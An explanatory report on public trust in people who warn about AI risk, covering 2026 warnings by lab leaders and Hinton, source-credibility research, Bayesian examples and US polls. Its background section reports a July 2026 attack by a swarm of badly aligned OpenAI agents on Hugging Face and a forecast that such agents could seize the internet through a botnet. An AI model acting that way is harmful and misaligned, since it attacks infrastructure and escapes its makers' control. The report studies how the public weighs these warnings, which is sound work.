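# Public trust in those who warn about AI risk, and whether deliberation can change it

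## Background: warnings about AI and the people who hear them

Warnings about AI risk are public statements that artificial intelligence (AI), or the race to build it, may cause serious harm, from cyberattacks and lost jobs to human extinction. Scientists, company heads, employees and politicians have all issued them. Most people who hear a warning cannot work out for themselves whether it is true, so they judge the messenger instead, the person or organization they see as making the claim. Trust is a willingness to rely on a source whose claims one cannot check.

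A forecast by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, shows how little a layperson can check. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) belonging to Anthropic's rival OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to seize the whole internet using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Anyone can confirm from the news that the attack happened, but it is harder to establish what the agents were trying to do, because reading the records of their activity takes training. Amodei's next premise, that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer because AI now helps to build AI, is also hard for a layperson to check because the work happens inside a handful of companies. The estimate of 6 to 12 months is a guess, and whether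 it is right depends on how fast capabilities grow and whether next year's agents are as badly aligned (as far from doing what their makers intend) as July's were.

Officials are not much better placed. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science advisers, replied to Amodei and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, "I don't see what you see in the lab", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Employees do see it, but they may not be free to talk. In a 2024 letter reported by The Hill, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies.

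Waiting to see who turns out to be right does not help much either. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. An estimate of 10 per cent implies a 90 per cent chance that the decade passes without this catastrophe, while a sceptic's estimate of nearly zero implies a chance of nearly 100 per cent. Ten years without the catastrophe would therefore do little to settle which estimate was right.

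The track records of people who warn about AI are also harder to judge than they look. *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026), an opinion piece in Blaze Media, criticises Amodei over an old warning. In 2019, when he was research director at OpenAI, the company withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2. The writer points out that the model "didn't destroy civilization". But by the writer's own account, the company was worried about fake news, impersonation and spam, so civilisation's survival doesn't show whether those worries were justified.

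### The warnings of July to September 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They feared that AI development could speed up beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing it. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that they wanted to be able to slow down if necessary and were not asking for an immediate slowdown. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei and two of his co-founders among the 1,134 people who signed on the first day. Of those, 267 withheld their names, according to a copy of the list saved that evening in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026).

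Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the statement's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and the blogger thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. This company support distinguishes the statement from the 2024 letter, which was a staff revolt. Company founders had now joined the sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres who had previously made most of the calls for a slowdown.

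More warnings followed in September. State lawmakers called the recent hacking by AI agents a warning shot (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Amodei's essay came out days later, on 12 September. He proposed that companies first admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments finally seek a global arrangement. He committed Anthropic to the first step at once. Altman and Elon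 Musk publicly agreed with his concerns.

On 16 September, Geoffrey Hinton briefed members of Congress behind closed doors. Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 and has warned of AI's dangers since. Senator Bernie Sanders convened the meeting and announced two other speakers, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, according to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026). When asked how long lawmakers had to act, Hinton replied, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year".

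The public got these warnings second-hand, and the reports differed in their details. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) places Hinton's one-year warning during the briefing, while Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, places it afterwards, as Hinton was leaving. The Korea Times' editorial *America needs responsible leadership on AI development. It has Trump instead* (2026) attributes to Coxon the figure of more than 10 per cent that Reuters attributes to Hubinger. This difference matters to readers who give more weight to someone who resigned than to someone who stayed.

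President Donald Trump rejected calls for regulation three times in three days, according to Scribner's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026). He told reporters that "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen. On 14 September he posted that AI needs no guardrail except a strong and smart president, and blamed a conspiracy that pleased only China, according to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that rushing to regulate would mean losing the race to China. According to the commentator Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese newspaper Global Times saw the essay as an attempt to hold China back. Sacks told the companies to go ahead and slow down if their unreleased models scared them, but to stop pretending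 that their motives were purely altruistic, since a damaging cyberattack would expose them to lawsuits.

Other critics thought Amodei asked for too little. After Amodei proposed legislation in November, Representative Greg Casar called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Trump's tone had softened a little by 4 December, when he said of superintelligence, "Sometimes it might be too super", as quoted in RealClearPolitics' *Trump Warns* (2026).

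Much of the dispute over AI risk is about the people giving the warnings: what they want, whom they serve, and whether they have been wrong before. This is roughly what one would expect when few of the people arguing can inspect the evidence.

### The developer, the expert and the assessment

"Do you trust them on AI?" can mean several things, and Anthropic's next model is an example. On 30 November Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, disclosed that the company had delayed the model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the delay was mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment.

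Someone who reads this news may trust Anthropic as a developer, and so expect the company to hold the model back again if something looks wrong. The same reader's trust in an expert who speaks about the danger, such as Hubinger or Coxon, depends on whether the expert seems to know the subject and to say what he believes. A reader may also trust or distrust a safety assessment, which is a documented judgement of a system's risks by the developer or an outside body. Anthropic issued a redacted risk report in August 2026, and a reader could ask whether the people who wrote such a report ran the right tests and whether the redactions hide anything important.

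People can combine these judgements in many ways. Someone who thinks Anthropic is reckless may believe Coxon more because he left. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the public should take Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power, which makes the expert's warning a reason to distrust the developer. The Blaze Media writer observes that Coxon's warning gains credibility from the companies he used to work for, so some of his standing as an expert comes from developers. A reader who trusts neither Anthropic nor its former staff might still accept an assessment that outside evaluators had confirmed. A survey question about "trust in AI companies" measures only trust in the developer.

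### Risk claims and safety claims

A risk claim is a statement that an AI system or AI development may cause serious harm, such as Amodei's forecast about the botnet. A safety claim is a statement that a system is safe enough, or that its risks are under control. Amodei (2026) came close to making one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, when he wrote that the risks of AI can never fall to zero but that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". That statement depends on making the right choices, but his assurance that no security incident had caused the delay, which Lotz also reported, was unconditional.

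Amodei made claims about both AI's safety and its risks within three months. These claims don't contradict each other, but readers have different reasons to be suspicious of each. A company that sells AI clearly gains when people believe its safety claims, but whether it gains from its risk claims is disputed. According to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*, portraying AI as immensely powerful and dangerous reinforces the idea that only a few companies can build it safely, which appeals to investors and frightens consumers. In the same article, Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, calls the bleak talk "part fundraising", while Paul Keary, who heads the consultancy Teneo, says that some executives argue the concern is genuine. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic's warnings had brought accusations of hype and of trying to shape regulation in its own favour. Anthropic's stock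 market listing between his two essays did not ease the suspicion.

AI leaders can show that their warnings are sincere by making sacrifices for safety. Altman said that he would keep OpenAI off the stock market until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, and Amodei called a six-week delay to Anthropic's pretraining "very substantial" in an industry where rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. But outsiders do not know when Anthropic would otherwise have begun pretraining, so they also have to trust the company about the size of the sacrifice.

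### What a warning changes

Uptake is the change a claim produces in its audience. Researchers can measure it as belief, worry, policy support and action, and they need to measure each one separately. After reading about Hinton's briefing, a person might believe AI is more likely to escape human control without feeling anxious about it or coming to favour a law. Action could mean writing to her representative or changing her vote.

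The measures need not move together. In separate questions in a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent of Americans were worried that AI companies were doing too little to prevent serious harm, while 55 per cent favoured slowing AI development. Neither figure measures uptake, because a level of opinion does not show what any one warning changed. For example, a voter who has never heard of Amodei may want slower development because of a nearby data centre.

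People can also believe a warning completely and do nothing. Often there is nothing useful they can do, because they don't decide when AI companies train their models, and one letter to Congress is unlikely to change the outcome. Anyone who did act would share any benefit with everyone, including those who made no effort. People may also assume that someone better placed is dealing with the problem.

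The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" are in a similar position, although they have much more influence over AI development. They wrote that intense competition discourages any company or country from slowing down on its own, and most of them presumably went back to work afterwards. The Korea Times' editorial writers saw this as a reason for doubt, since nothing stops worried developers from slowing down by themselves. Inaction is some evidence of disbelief, but it is weak evidence when acting alone achieves little, and this applies to both engineers and newspaper readers.

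### Warranted trust

Trust is warranted when it matches how reliable the source is. People can trust too little, by dismissing a source that is usually right, or too much, by relying on one that is often wrong. A campaign that raises trust in all sources corrects the first mistake but makes the second worse.

Suppose the public trusts two messengers equally, though one is right nine times in ten and the other five times in ten. If people come to trust both more by the same amount, they are no better at telling which is more reliable. They are better off if they come to trust the more reliable one more and the other less, even though average trust may not change. A study that reports only average trust would miss this improvement.

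In late September Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditing. The companies have promised to hire the auditors by the end of 2026 and want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Anyone whose confidence in the companies' safety claims rose when the accord was signed was relying on checks that the companies had yet to put in place.

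Researchers have no record of accuracy for forecasts of catastrophe against which to compare trust. They have to rely on indirect signs of reliability, such as what a source has access to, how accurate it has been on claims that others could check, and whether anyone independent could contradict it.

### Citizens who have time to ask

Amodei wrote in September that slower progress would leave more time for "the necessary public deliberations", without saying what form these might take. One established form is the mini-public, a group of citizens chosen largely by lot to learn about an issue, discuss it and give a judgement. Organisers usually balance the draw so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age and education. Members of a mini-public on AI would still have to rely on what others tell them about the risks, since a few days of briefings will not teach anyone to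 audit a frontier model. But they can put the same question to a developer and to its critics and compare the answers, which someone reading the news cannot do.

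## Theories of how people judge a source they cannot check

Since at least the 1930s, psychologists have measured how much a messenger's name matters. Early studies attached a prestigious name to a statement and asked people whether they agreed. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) tested whether a name could change people's opinions when the question no longer mentioned that name.

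In one experiment, Yale students read four articles on topics then in dispute, and the source named at the end of each article varied from student to student. An article on whether a practical atomic submarine could yet be built was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper Pravda. In an apparently unrelated survey five days earlier, 94 per cent of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1 per cent had rated Pravda trustworthy.

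Immediately after students read the articles, their opinions had moved towards the article's position in a net 23.0 per cent of cases when the source was credible and 6.6 per cent when it was not, after subtracting those who moved away. The gap was widest for the article on the submarine, where the net shift was 36 per cent for Oppenheimer and zero for Pravda. On the future of cinemas, a gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than Fortune magazine. The students learned the facts equally well from both kinds of source, so a distrusted name made them less willing to accept the conclusion but did not make them read less carefully.

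Each source argued for the submarine in some booklets and against it in others, so trust in Oppenheimer pulled some students towards the right answer and others towards the wrong one. The experiment shows that a source's credibility strongly influences people's opinions, but it can't show whether the students' trust was warranted.

Four weeks later, the credible sources had lost almost all of their advantage. Agreement with them had fallen by 10.7 percentage points, while agreement with the distrusted sources had risen by 7.4. Hovland and Weiss called the rise a "sleeper effect", a term from earlier research on Army films. They proposed that people still remember an argument after they stop discounting it because of its source. They had too few students to check whether those who forgot the source's name were the ones who changed their minds. Only 61 of the 223 students attended all three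 sessions, and all of them read the articles because a lecturer asked them to.

Hovland and Weiss also expected no sleeper effect when people associate a messenger so closely with a position that the issue itself reminds them of him. Geoffrey Hinton may now be such a messenger on AI. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent is more likely to show the effect, because newspapers have attributed it to two different people.

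People do not always rely this heavily on the source. Chaiken (1980) contrasted listeners who work through the arguments with listeners who use a shortcut, such as judging by who is speaking. People are more likely to use the shortcut when a topic does not affect them much. *The persuasive effects of source credibility* (Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt, 1978) reports two experiments in which high credibility could help, hinder or make no difference to persuasion. The listener's initial opinion was an important reason for the variation.

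### Ability, benevolence and integrity

The word "credible" covers several judgements. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) separates three of them in a model of trust between people at work. Ability means skill in a particular domain. Benevolence means wanting to do good to the trusting person, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable, so most people would not say that a company that consistently pursued profit at any cost had integrity. People also differ in how readily they trust anyone, which matters most when they know nothing about the person they are judging.

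Doubt about a source's ability, benevolence or integrity can undermine trust. Hinton's ability in computer science is not in question, but his estimate that lawmakers have about a year depends partly on how fast companies and governments move, which is outside that field. When David Sacks questioned the AI companies' altruism, he was attacking their benevolence and integrity, not their ability.

Mayer and colleagues proposed that integrity matters most early in a relationship, because people learn about another person's benevolence mainly by dealing with him. Almost nobody who hears an AI warning will deal with the person who gave it. If the proposal holds for public figures, a messenger's apparent honesty should count for more than his apparent kindness. Mayer and colleagues also pointed out that people can cooperate without trust when someone else would punish bad behaviour. A person could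 use an AI product from a developer she distrusts because she expects a regulator to punish the developer if it behaves badly.

Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015), in *Measuring Laypeople’s Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, adapted the three components to experts whom people come across online. Integrity here includes following scientific standards, and benevolence includes goodwill towards society. Their questionnaire asks readers to place an expert between 14 pairs of opposites, such as competent and incompetent. In one experiment, 137 people read a short blog post about neurology and rated six possible authors on scales from 1 to 7:

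| Possible author | Expertise | Integrity | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical student, three semesters in | 3.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Internationally recognised professor | 6.4 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Neurologist accused of putting profit before drug safety | 4.7 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Neurologist who wants his research to help patients | 5.9 | 5.7 | 5.9 |

(The other two authors differed in how openly they reported their findings.) Both neurologists in the table had doctorates and worked at universities, yet the one accused of chasing profit scored more than a point lower on expertise. Doubts about competence affected the other ratings less, and the student scored only about half a point below the professor on integrity and benevolence.

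If people judge AI executives in the same way, they will give an executive they suspect of chasing profit somewhat less credit for understanding his own models, even though he is unusually well placed to understand them. But the accused neurologist had also failed to study a drug's side effects properly, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the profit motive. The participants were mostly young, female and highly educated, and the researchers recruited many of them through a German university.

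Integrity and benevolence are also hard to tell apart in practice. Ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.63 in one of the team's samples and 0.71 in another, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

### When a claim runs against the speaker's interest

People can't observe a stranger's honesty, but they can ask what he stands to gain. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes a 1978 experiment in which Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken tested this with a story about a polluted river. In the story, the main employer in a small town could overhaul its waste disposal and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk polluting the river permanently. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favor of protecting the river. The experimenters varied whether his past ties were to industry or to environmental interests, and whether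 he spoke to company workers or to a friendlier crowd of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism.

Listeners had two reasons to doubt the lawyer. When he had environmental ties, they thought he was sincere but had a slanted picture of the facts, which the researchers called knowledge bias. When he told a friendly crowd what it wanted to hear, they thought he might not be saying what he believed, which the researchers called reporting bias. Both suspicions made him less persuasive. He was more persuasive when his position went against his background or his audience, because listeners could then find no obvious explanation for it except the facts.

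Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic weakens only one of these suspicions. He no longer has an employer's interests to protect, so he has less reason to distort the truth. A reader who thinks Anthropic's staff talk each other into expecting catastrophe can still regard him as sincere but wrong.

A company head who warns about his own product is harder to judge, because listeners may hear either an admission against his own interest or an advertisement of the product's power. On this theory, whether listeners believe him depends on which they hear, so the same speech by Amodei could persuade one person and make another more suspicious. To predict the speech's effect, a researcher has to find out what listeners think he gains by it. *Trust in sources of information about genetically modified food risks* took this approach to an older controversy. Its participants rated how far they trusted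 each source and whether the source had a vested interest in misinforming them.

Speaking against one's interest can help a messenger only so much. In a 1968 experiment that Wood cites, a speaker who said what people expected of him lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as a speaker they knew nothing about. Self-interest may therefore hurt a messenger less than one would think. Wood also expected that listeners would not attribute a claim to the facts if it was too far from their own view, whoever made it. Coxon's warning is probably that far from many people's views. If Wood was right, an insider's candour helps least with the most alarming warnings.

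*No harm in being self-corrective*, a study in which participants rated a fictional researcher, concluded that researchers gain trust when they criticise their own work and say they will do better. An AI company's admissions are open to more suspicion because people could take them for marketing, whereas few would see a researcher's admission of weak findings that way.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a speaker's interests should matter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that some AI risk is serious. She believes a certain scientist would warn with probability 0.8 if the risk were serious and 0.2 if it were not. Out of 100 such risks, 10 would be serious, and the scientist would warn about 8 of those and 18 of the other 90. Of his 26 warnings, 8 would be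 correct, so hearing one should raise her estimate to 8/26, or about 31 per cent.

The same sum gives very different answers for other speakers:

| What the listener hears | Chance of hearing it if the risk is serious | Chance if it is not | Her estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist warns | 0.8 | 0.2 | 31% |
| Executive warns, and she thinks he gains by it | 0.8 | 0.7 | 11% |
| Executive warns, and she thinks he loses by it | 0.5 | 0.05 | 53% |
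| Developer says "it is safe" | 0.9 | 0.95 | 9.5% |

How much a listener should learn from a warning depends only on the ratio between the chance that the speaker would give it if the risk were serious and the chance that he would give it if the risk were not. An executive who gains by warning would warn in almost any case, so she learns very little from his warning. An executive who loses by warning often keeps quiet even when the risk is serious, but he hardly ever raises a false alarm, so his warning carries more weight than the scientist's.

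Usually the listener will not know which kind of executive she is hearing. If she thinks the two are equally likely, his warning should raise her estimate to about 16 per cent, which is much closer to 11 than to 53, because the warning is also evidence about his motives. Executives who gain by warning do it far more often, so after hearing him she should think it 88 per cent likely that he is one of them. A reader who becomes more cynical about Amodei each time he warns may therefore be reasonable.

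The developer's assurance barely changes her estimate of the risk because she expected to hear it. If the developer refused to call the product safe, her estimate should nearly double, to 18 per cent.

Several warnings are stronger evidence than one only if the speakers reached their views independently. A second scientist who had done his own work would raise the listener's confidence from 31 to 64 per cent, while one who was repeating the first would leave it at 31. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" work at a few companies and presumably read much of the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views independently.

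People do not consciously make these calculations, and their judgments do not always match the results. The Yale students came to agree more with Pravda over four weeks without learning anything new in its favour. But the rule gives a standard for warranted trust. It also narrows the argument about company heads to how often they would give the same warning if the risk were small.

### Shared values, past record and knowledge

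Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist, who study how people perceive risk, distinguish trust from confidence. They think trust comes from shared values and confidence from past performance. *Salient value similarity, social trust, and risk/benefit perception* (Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth, 2000) defines social trust as a willingness to rely on the people responsible for managing technology, medicine and similar matters. In this account, people rely on managers who seem to care about the same things they do in the case at hand.

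If people believe sources with a good record, those who warn about AI should publish forecasts that others can check. If people believe sources who share their values, it would be better to find messengers who care about what the audience cares about, such as jobs, children or competition with China. Shared values probably matter more than a record for catastrophic risks, because nobody has much of a record there. Even when there is a record, people may judge it by their opinion of the person. For example, OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019 looks like a false alarm to critics and reasonable caution to sympathisers.

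*Who do we trust on climate change, and why?* draws on a 2023 survey of 6,479 adults in 13 countries. Asked what makes a communicator trustworthy, respondents most often chose backing claims with data and research. Shared values and not profiting directly were also popular answers. But people may not know what sways them, and other survey results fit the shared-values account better. Across the whole sample, friends, family and "people like me" were among the most trusted sources, although few of them probably had much climate data. Whether someone believed in climate change accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in trust in climate experts, but less than half a per cent of the variation in trust in "people like me".

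How much people know about a subject also seems to affect how much they rely on trust. In another study from 2000, Siegrist and George Cvetkovich asked people to rate a range of hazards. Trust in the authorities was associated with lower perceived risk and higher perceived benefit when people knew little about a hazard, but not when they felt well informed, probably because people who can judge a danger themselves have less need to rely on others. People know much more about some AI risks than others. An illustrator can see how image generators have affected her commissions, but she has no experience of an AI system escaping human control, so her trust in the person warning her should affect her view of the second risk more. Siegrist's 2021 review, *Trust and Risk Perception*, supports the view that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the group of people asked.

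### Is trust lost faster than it is gained?

In research on nuclear power, the psychologist Paul Slovic found that bad news lowered people's reported trust much more than good news raised it. He called this the asymmetry principle. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), he blamed conflicts over risk on social and technological changes that systematically destroy trust, rather than on public ignorance or irrationality.

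A rational person would often show the same asymmetry. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1 per cent of a careful developer's releases cause an accident, and 20 per cent of a careless developer's do. She cannot tell which kind of developer she is dealing with, so she starts at 50:50. One release without an accident should raise her estimate that the developer is careful to 55 per cent, while one accident should cut it to 5 per cent. A single accident is strong evidence of carelessness because careful developers rarely have them. A steep fall in trust after an AI incident may therefore be an accurate response.

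Later studies found that the principle does not apply equally to everyone. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified (GM) food. Bad news again had more effect overall, mainly because most people already opposed GM food. People with clear views for or against it interpreted events to fit those views. Among people in the middle, bad news still had more effect than good news. The two surveys in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), on nuclear power and the food supply, likewise found that both people's initial trust and whether the news was good or bad mattered. Bearth and Siegrist (2021), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, questioned the general idea that the public has lost its trust, using the Fukushima nuclear accident as a case study.

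The principle is hard to apply to people who warn about AI, because bad news about AI can improve their record. The attack on Hugging Face in July gave people reason to trust OpenAI less as a developer and to take earlier warnings about AI agents more seriously. A company that both builds AI and warns about it could lose trust as a developer but gain it as a source of warnings.

### Who counts as an expert

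People may also decide whether they believe a message first and then judge the messenger accordingly, whereas the theories above assume the opposite order. In 2011 Dan Kahan and colleagues showed Americans descriptions of fictional scientists with excellent credentials and varied which side each one took on climate change, nuclear waste or concealed handguns. Participants were more likely to accept a scientist as an expert when his position fitted the outlook of their own cultural group. Kahan calls this cultural cognition. It implies that two groups can both respect science and still disagree about what scientists think, because they accept different people as experts.

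The students at Yale had already shown something similar. Their own opinion affected their judgement of an article about as much as its author did. When the source was credible, students who already agreed with the article's position thought its conclusion justified 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the rest. When the source was distrusted, the figure for those who already agreed was 51 per cent.

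It can be reasonable to judge an expert by whether he agrees with you. Someone with good reasons to think a risk is tiny should doubt a person who calls it huge. But people go wrong when they count their own opinion twice, by deciding that Hinton is unreliable because he warns about AI and then treating his unreliability as a new reason to dismiss the warning.

If Trump and Johnson keep dismissing the warnings while Sanders and Casar repeat them, Republicans and Democrats may come to disagree about whether Hinton is an expert on AI danger. Opinion had not split cleanly by party by September, since the worried majority in the Reuters/Ipsos poll was too large to come from one party.

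### Does trust come first?

The most damaging objection to trust-building campaigns is that trust may result from what people think of a technology. *Trust in risk regulation* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2005) compared two models using three sets of British data on GM food. In the first, trust in regulators lowers perceived risk, which makes the food acceptable. In the second, people's answers about risk, benefit and trust all express a general feeling about GM food. The second model fitted the data better, and a measure of general feeling accounted for much of what the answers had in common.

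If the same is true of AI, people who dislike it will say they distrust its regulators, and a better regulator will not change their minds. Low trust in AI companies in polls might mostly reflect dislike of AI.

Surveys, as Siegrist points out, are weak evidence of whether trust shapes opinions or results from them. Experiments show that the messenger can make a difference. When Hovland and Weiss varied the names at the end of the articles, opinions changed accordingly, which could not have happened if trust were always a result of opinion. But their students had known for years what they thought of Oppenheimer and Pravda. Few people have a view of an AI safety institute they have barely heard of, so when a pollster asks whether they trust it, they may have only their feelings about AI to go on. Trust may well shape opinions when the messenger is famous, but result from them when the institution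 is obscure.

### What would tell the theories apart

| Account | What it predicts about AI warnings | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker's interest | A company head persuades people who think that warning hurts him | Belief stays the same when people learn what he gains or loses |
| Shared values | People believe messengers who care about the same things | A messenger's record matters more than his values |
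| Past performance | Accurate forecasts earn belief across the political spectrum | People ignore forecasts that came true |
| Low knowledge | Trust matters more for loss of control than for job losses | Trust matters equally for both |
| Asymmetry | A false alarm costs a messenger more than an accurate warning earns him | Undecided people react equally to both |
| Group identity | A scientist loses standing with a group when he takes the other side | His standing stays the same |
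| Trust as a consequence | People who come to like AI also come to trust its regulators | Their trust in regulators does not change |

An ordinary poll is little help in telling these theories apart. If people who dislike AI trust Hinton more than people who like it do, shared values, group identity, or trust being a consequence of people's attitudes to AI could explain the difference equally well.

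An experiment could distinguish between most of these theories. Researchers would first record participants' views on AI and which party they support. They would then show everyone a statement by the same little-known scientist or executive, randomly varying whether he warns or reassures, whether he is said to gain or lose by it, and whether his earlier forecasts are said to have come true. If the speaker's interest matters most, information about what he gains or loses should change how much people believe him, whatever their politics. If group identity matters most, Republicans and Democrats should disagree about his expertise, and their judgments should reverse when he takes the opposite position. Asking participants again four weeks later would show whether they remembered the warning but had forgotten their doubts about the speaker.

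To test whether trust in regulators is a consequence of how people feel about AI, researchers would have to change those feelings without mentioning any regulator, perhaps by showing people a medical use they had not heard of, and then ask how much they trust regulators. Asymmetry is harder to test because people are poor judges of how they would react to an imagined accident. Researchers would need to question the same people before and after real events, so the survey would have to start before the next incident.

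## Surveys: whom people trust on AI and which warnings they accept

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared how people saw AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. It surveyed a panel that represents US adults. In November 2023, 1,538 people answered questions about climate science, and in February 2025, well before the warnings of 2026, 1,716 answered questions about AI and science in general.

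Respondents rated 13 statements on a five-point scale, and the researchers grouped the statements into five factors. Credibility is about whether scientists seem competent and trustworthy. Prudence is about whether they seem careful, including about consequences they did not intend. The other three factors are whether scientists seem unbiased, whether they correct their own mistakes, and whether their work benefits the country and the respondent. These are some of the average scores, where higher is more favourable:

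| Statement about | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Climate scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthiness | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Sharing my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Cutting corners | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.12 |
| Benefit to me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |

AI scientists had the worst overall rating of the three groups. Walter and colleagues attribute this mainly to one part of prudence, the belief that AI science causes unintended consequences. AI scientists scored lower on this than on any other statement in both 2024 and 2025.

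"Imprudent" slightly misdescribes what people thought, though, because they considered AI scientists only a little more likely than other scientists to cut corners. AI scientists also scored worse than scientists in general by 0.59 points on trustworthiness, 0.52 on unintended consequences and 0.26 on competence. In Mayer and colleagues' terms for trust at work, the public doubted AI scientists' benevolence and integrity more than their ability.

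A low score for unintended consequences is also partly a judgement about AI rather than the people who study it. Anyone who accepts Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about unintended harm ought to give AI scientists a low score here. The low ratings therefore don't imply that people would disbelieve an AI scientist who told them AI was dangerous. The statements also treated AI scientists as one group, so a respondent could have been thinking of a university professor or an engineer at OpenAI.

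The ratings barely changed between 2024 and 2025, although more people were using AI, so unfamiliarity probably does not explain them. They also predicted policy views poorly. Ratings and political ideology together explained 20 per cent of the variation in support for federal funding of AI research, compared with 46 per cent for science in general and 61 per cent for climate science. The best predictor of support for AI funding was whether people expected to benefit.

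### A weak party divide

Liberals rated all three groups of scientists more highly than conservatives did. The gap was 0.28 points for AI scientists and 0.85 for scientists in general in 2025, and 1.32 for climate scientists in 2023. Ideology explained 31 per cent of the variation in ratings of climate scientists but only 2 per cent for AI scientists. Adding media habits raised these figures to 49 and 7 per cent, so whether someone watches Fox News is a weak predictor of how they rate AI scientists. Dror Walter said in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* that AI had not become politicised in the United States, "at least not yet".

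A survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025 produced mostly similar results. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, found that 49 per cent of Democrats and 47 per cent of Republicans considered AI very or extremely risky for society. The difference by age was larger, at 57 per cent of people aged 18 to 25 and 44 per cent of those over 65. Eom and colleagues also say that Democrats and Republicans differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, but they give no figures, so it is unclear whether this difference is larger than the small gap that Walter and colleagues found.

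### The polls of September 2026

Public First, a London polling company, questioned 2,064 US adults online for the news site Politico from 13 to 15 September, just after Dario Amodei published his first essay. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 per cent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent called it moderate. In total, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk. About half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings, while 26 per cent said the leaders were marketing their products by making them look more powerful or important.

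Futurism's headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) is exaggerated. Two in five of that majority rated the risk "moderate", which could mean a 5 per cent chance to one person and a 40 per cent chance to another. Twenty-two per cent of Americans thought the risk very small or non-existent.

The Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, conducted online over four days ending on 20 September, was about what the companies were doing, not about extinction. The Straits Times reported that 69 per cent of respondents had followed the news of companies calling for a slowdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worried about AI models harming people of their own accord.

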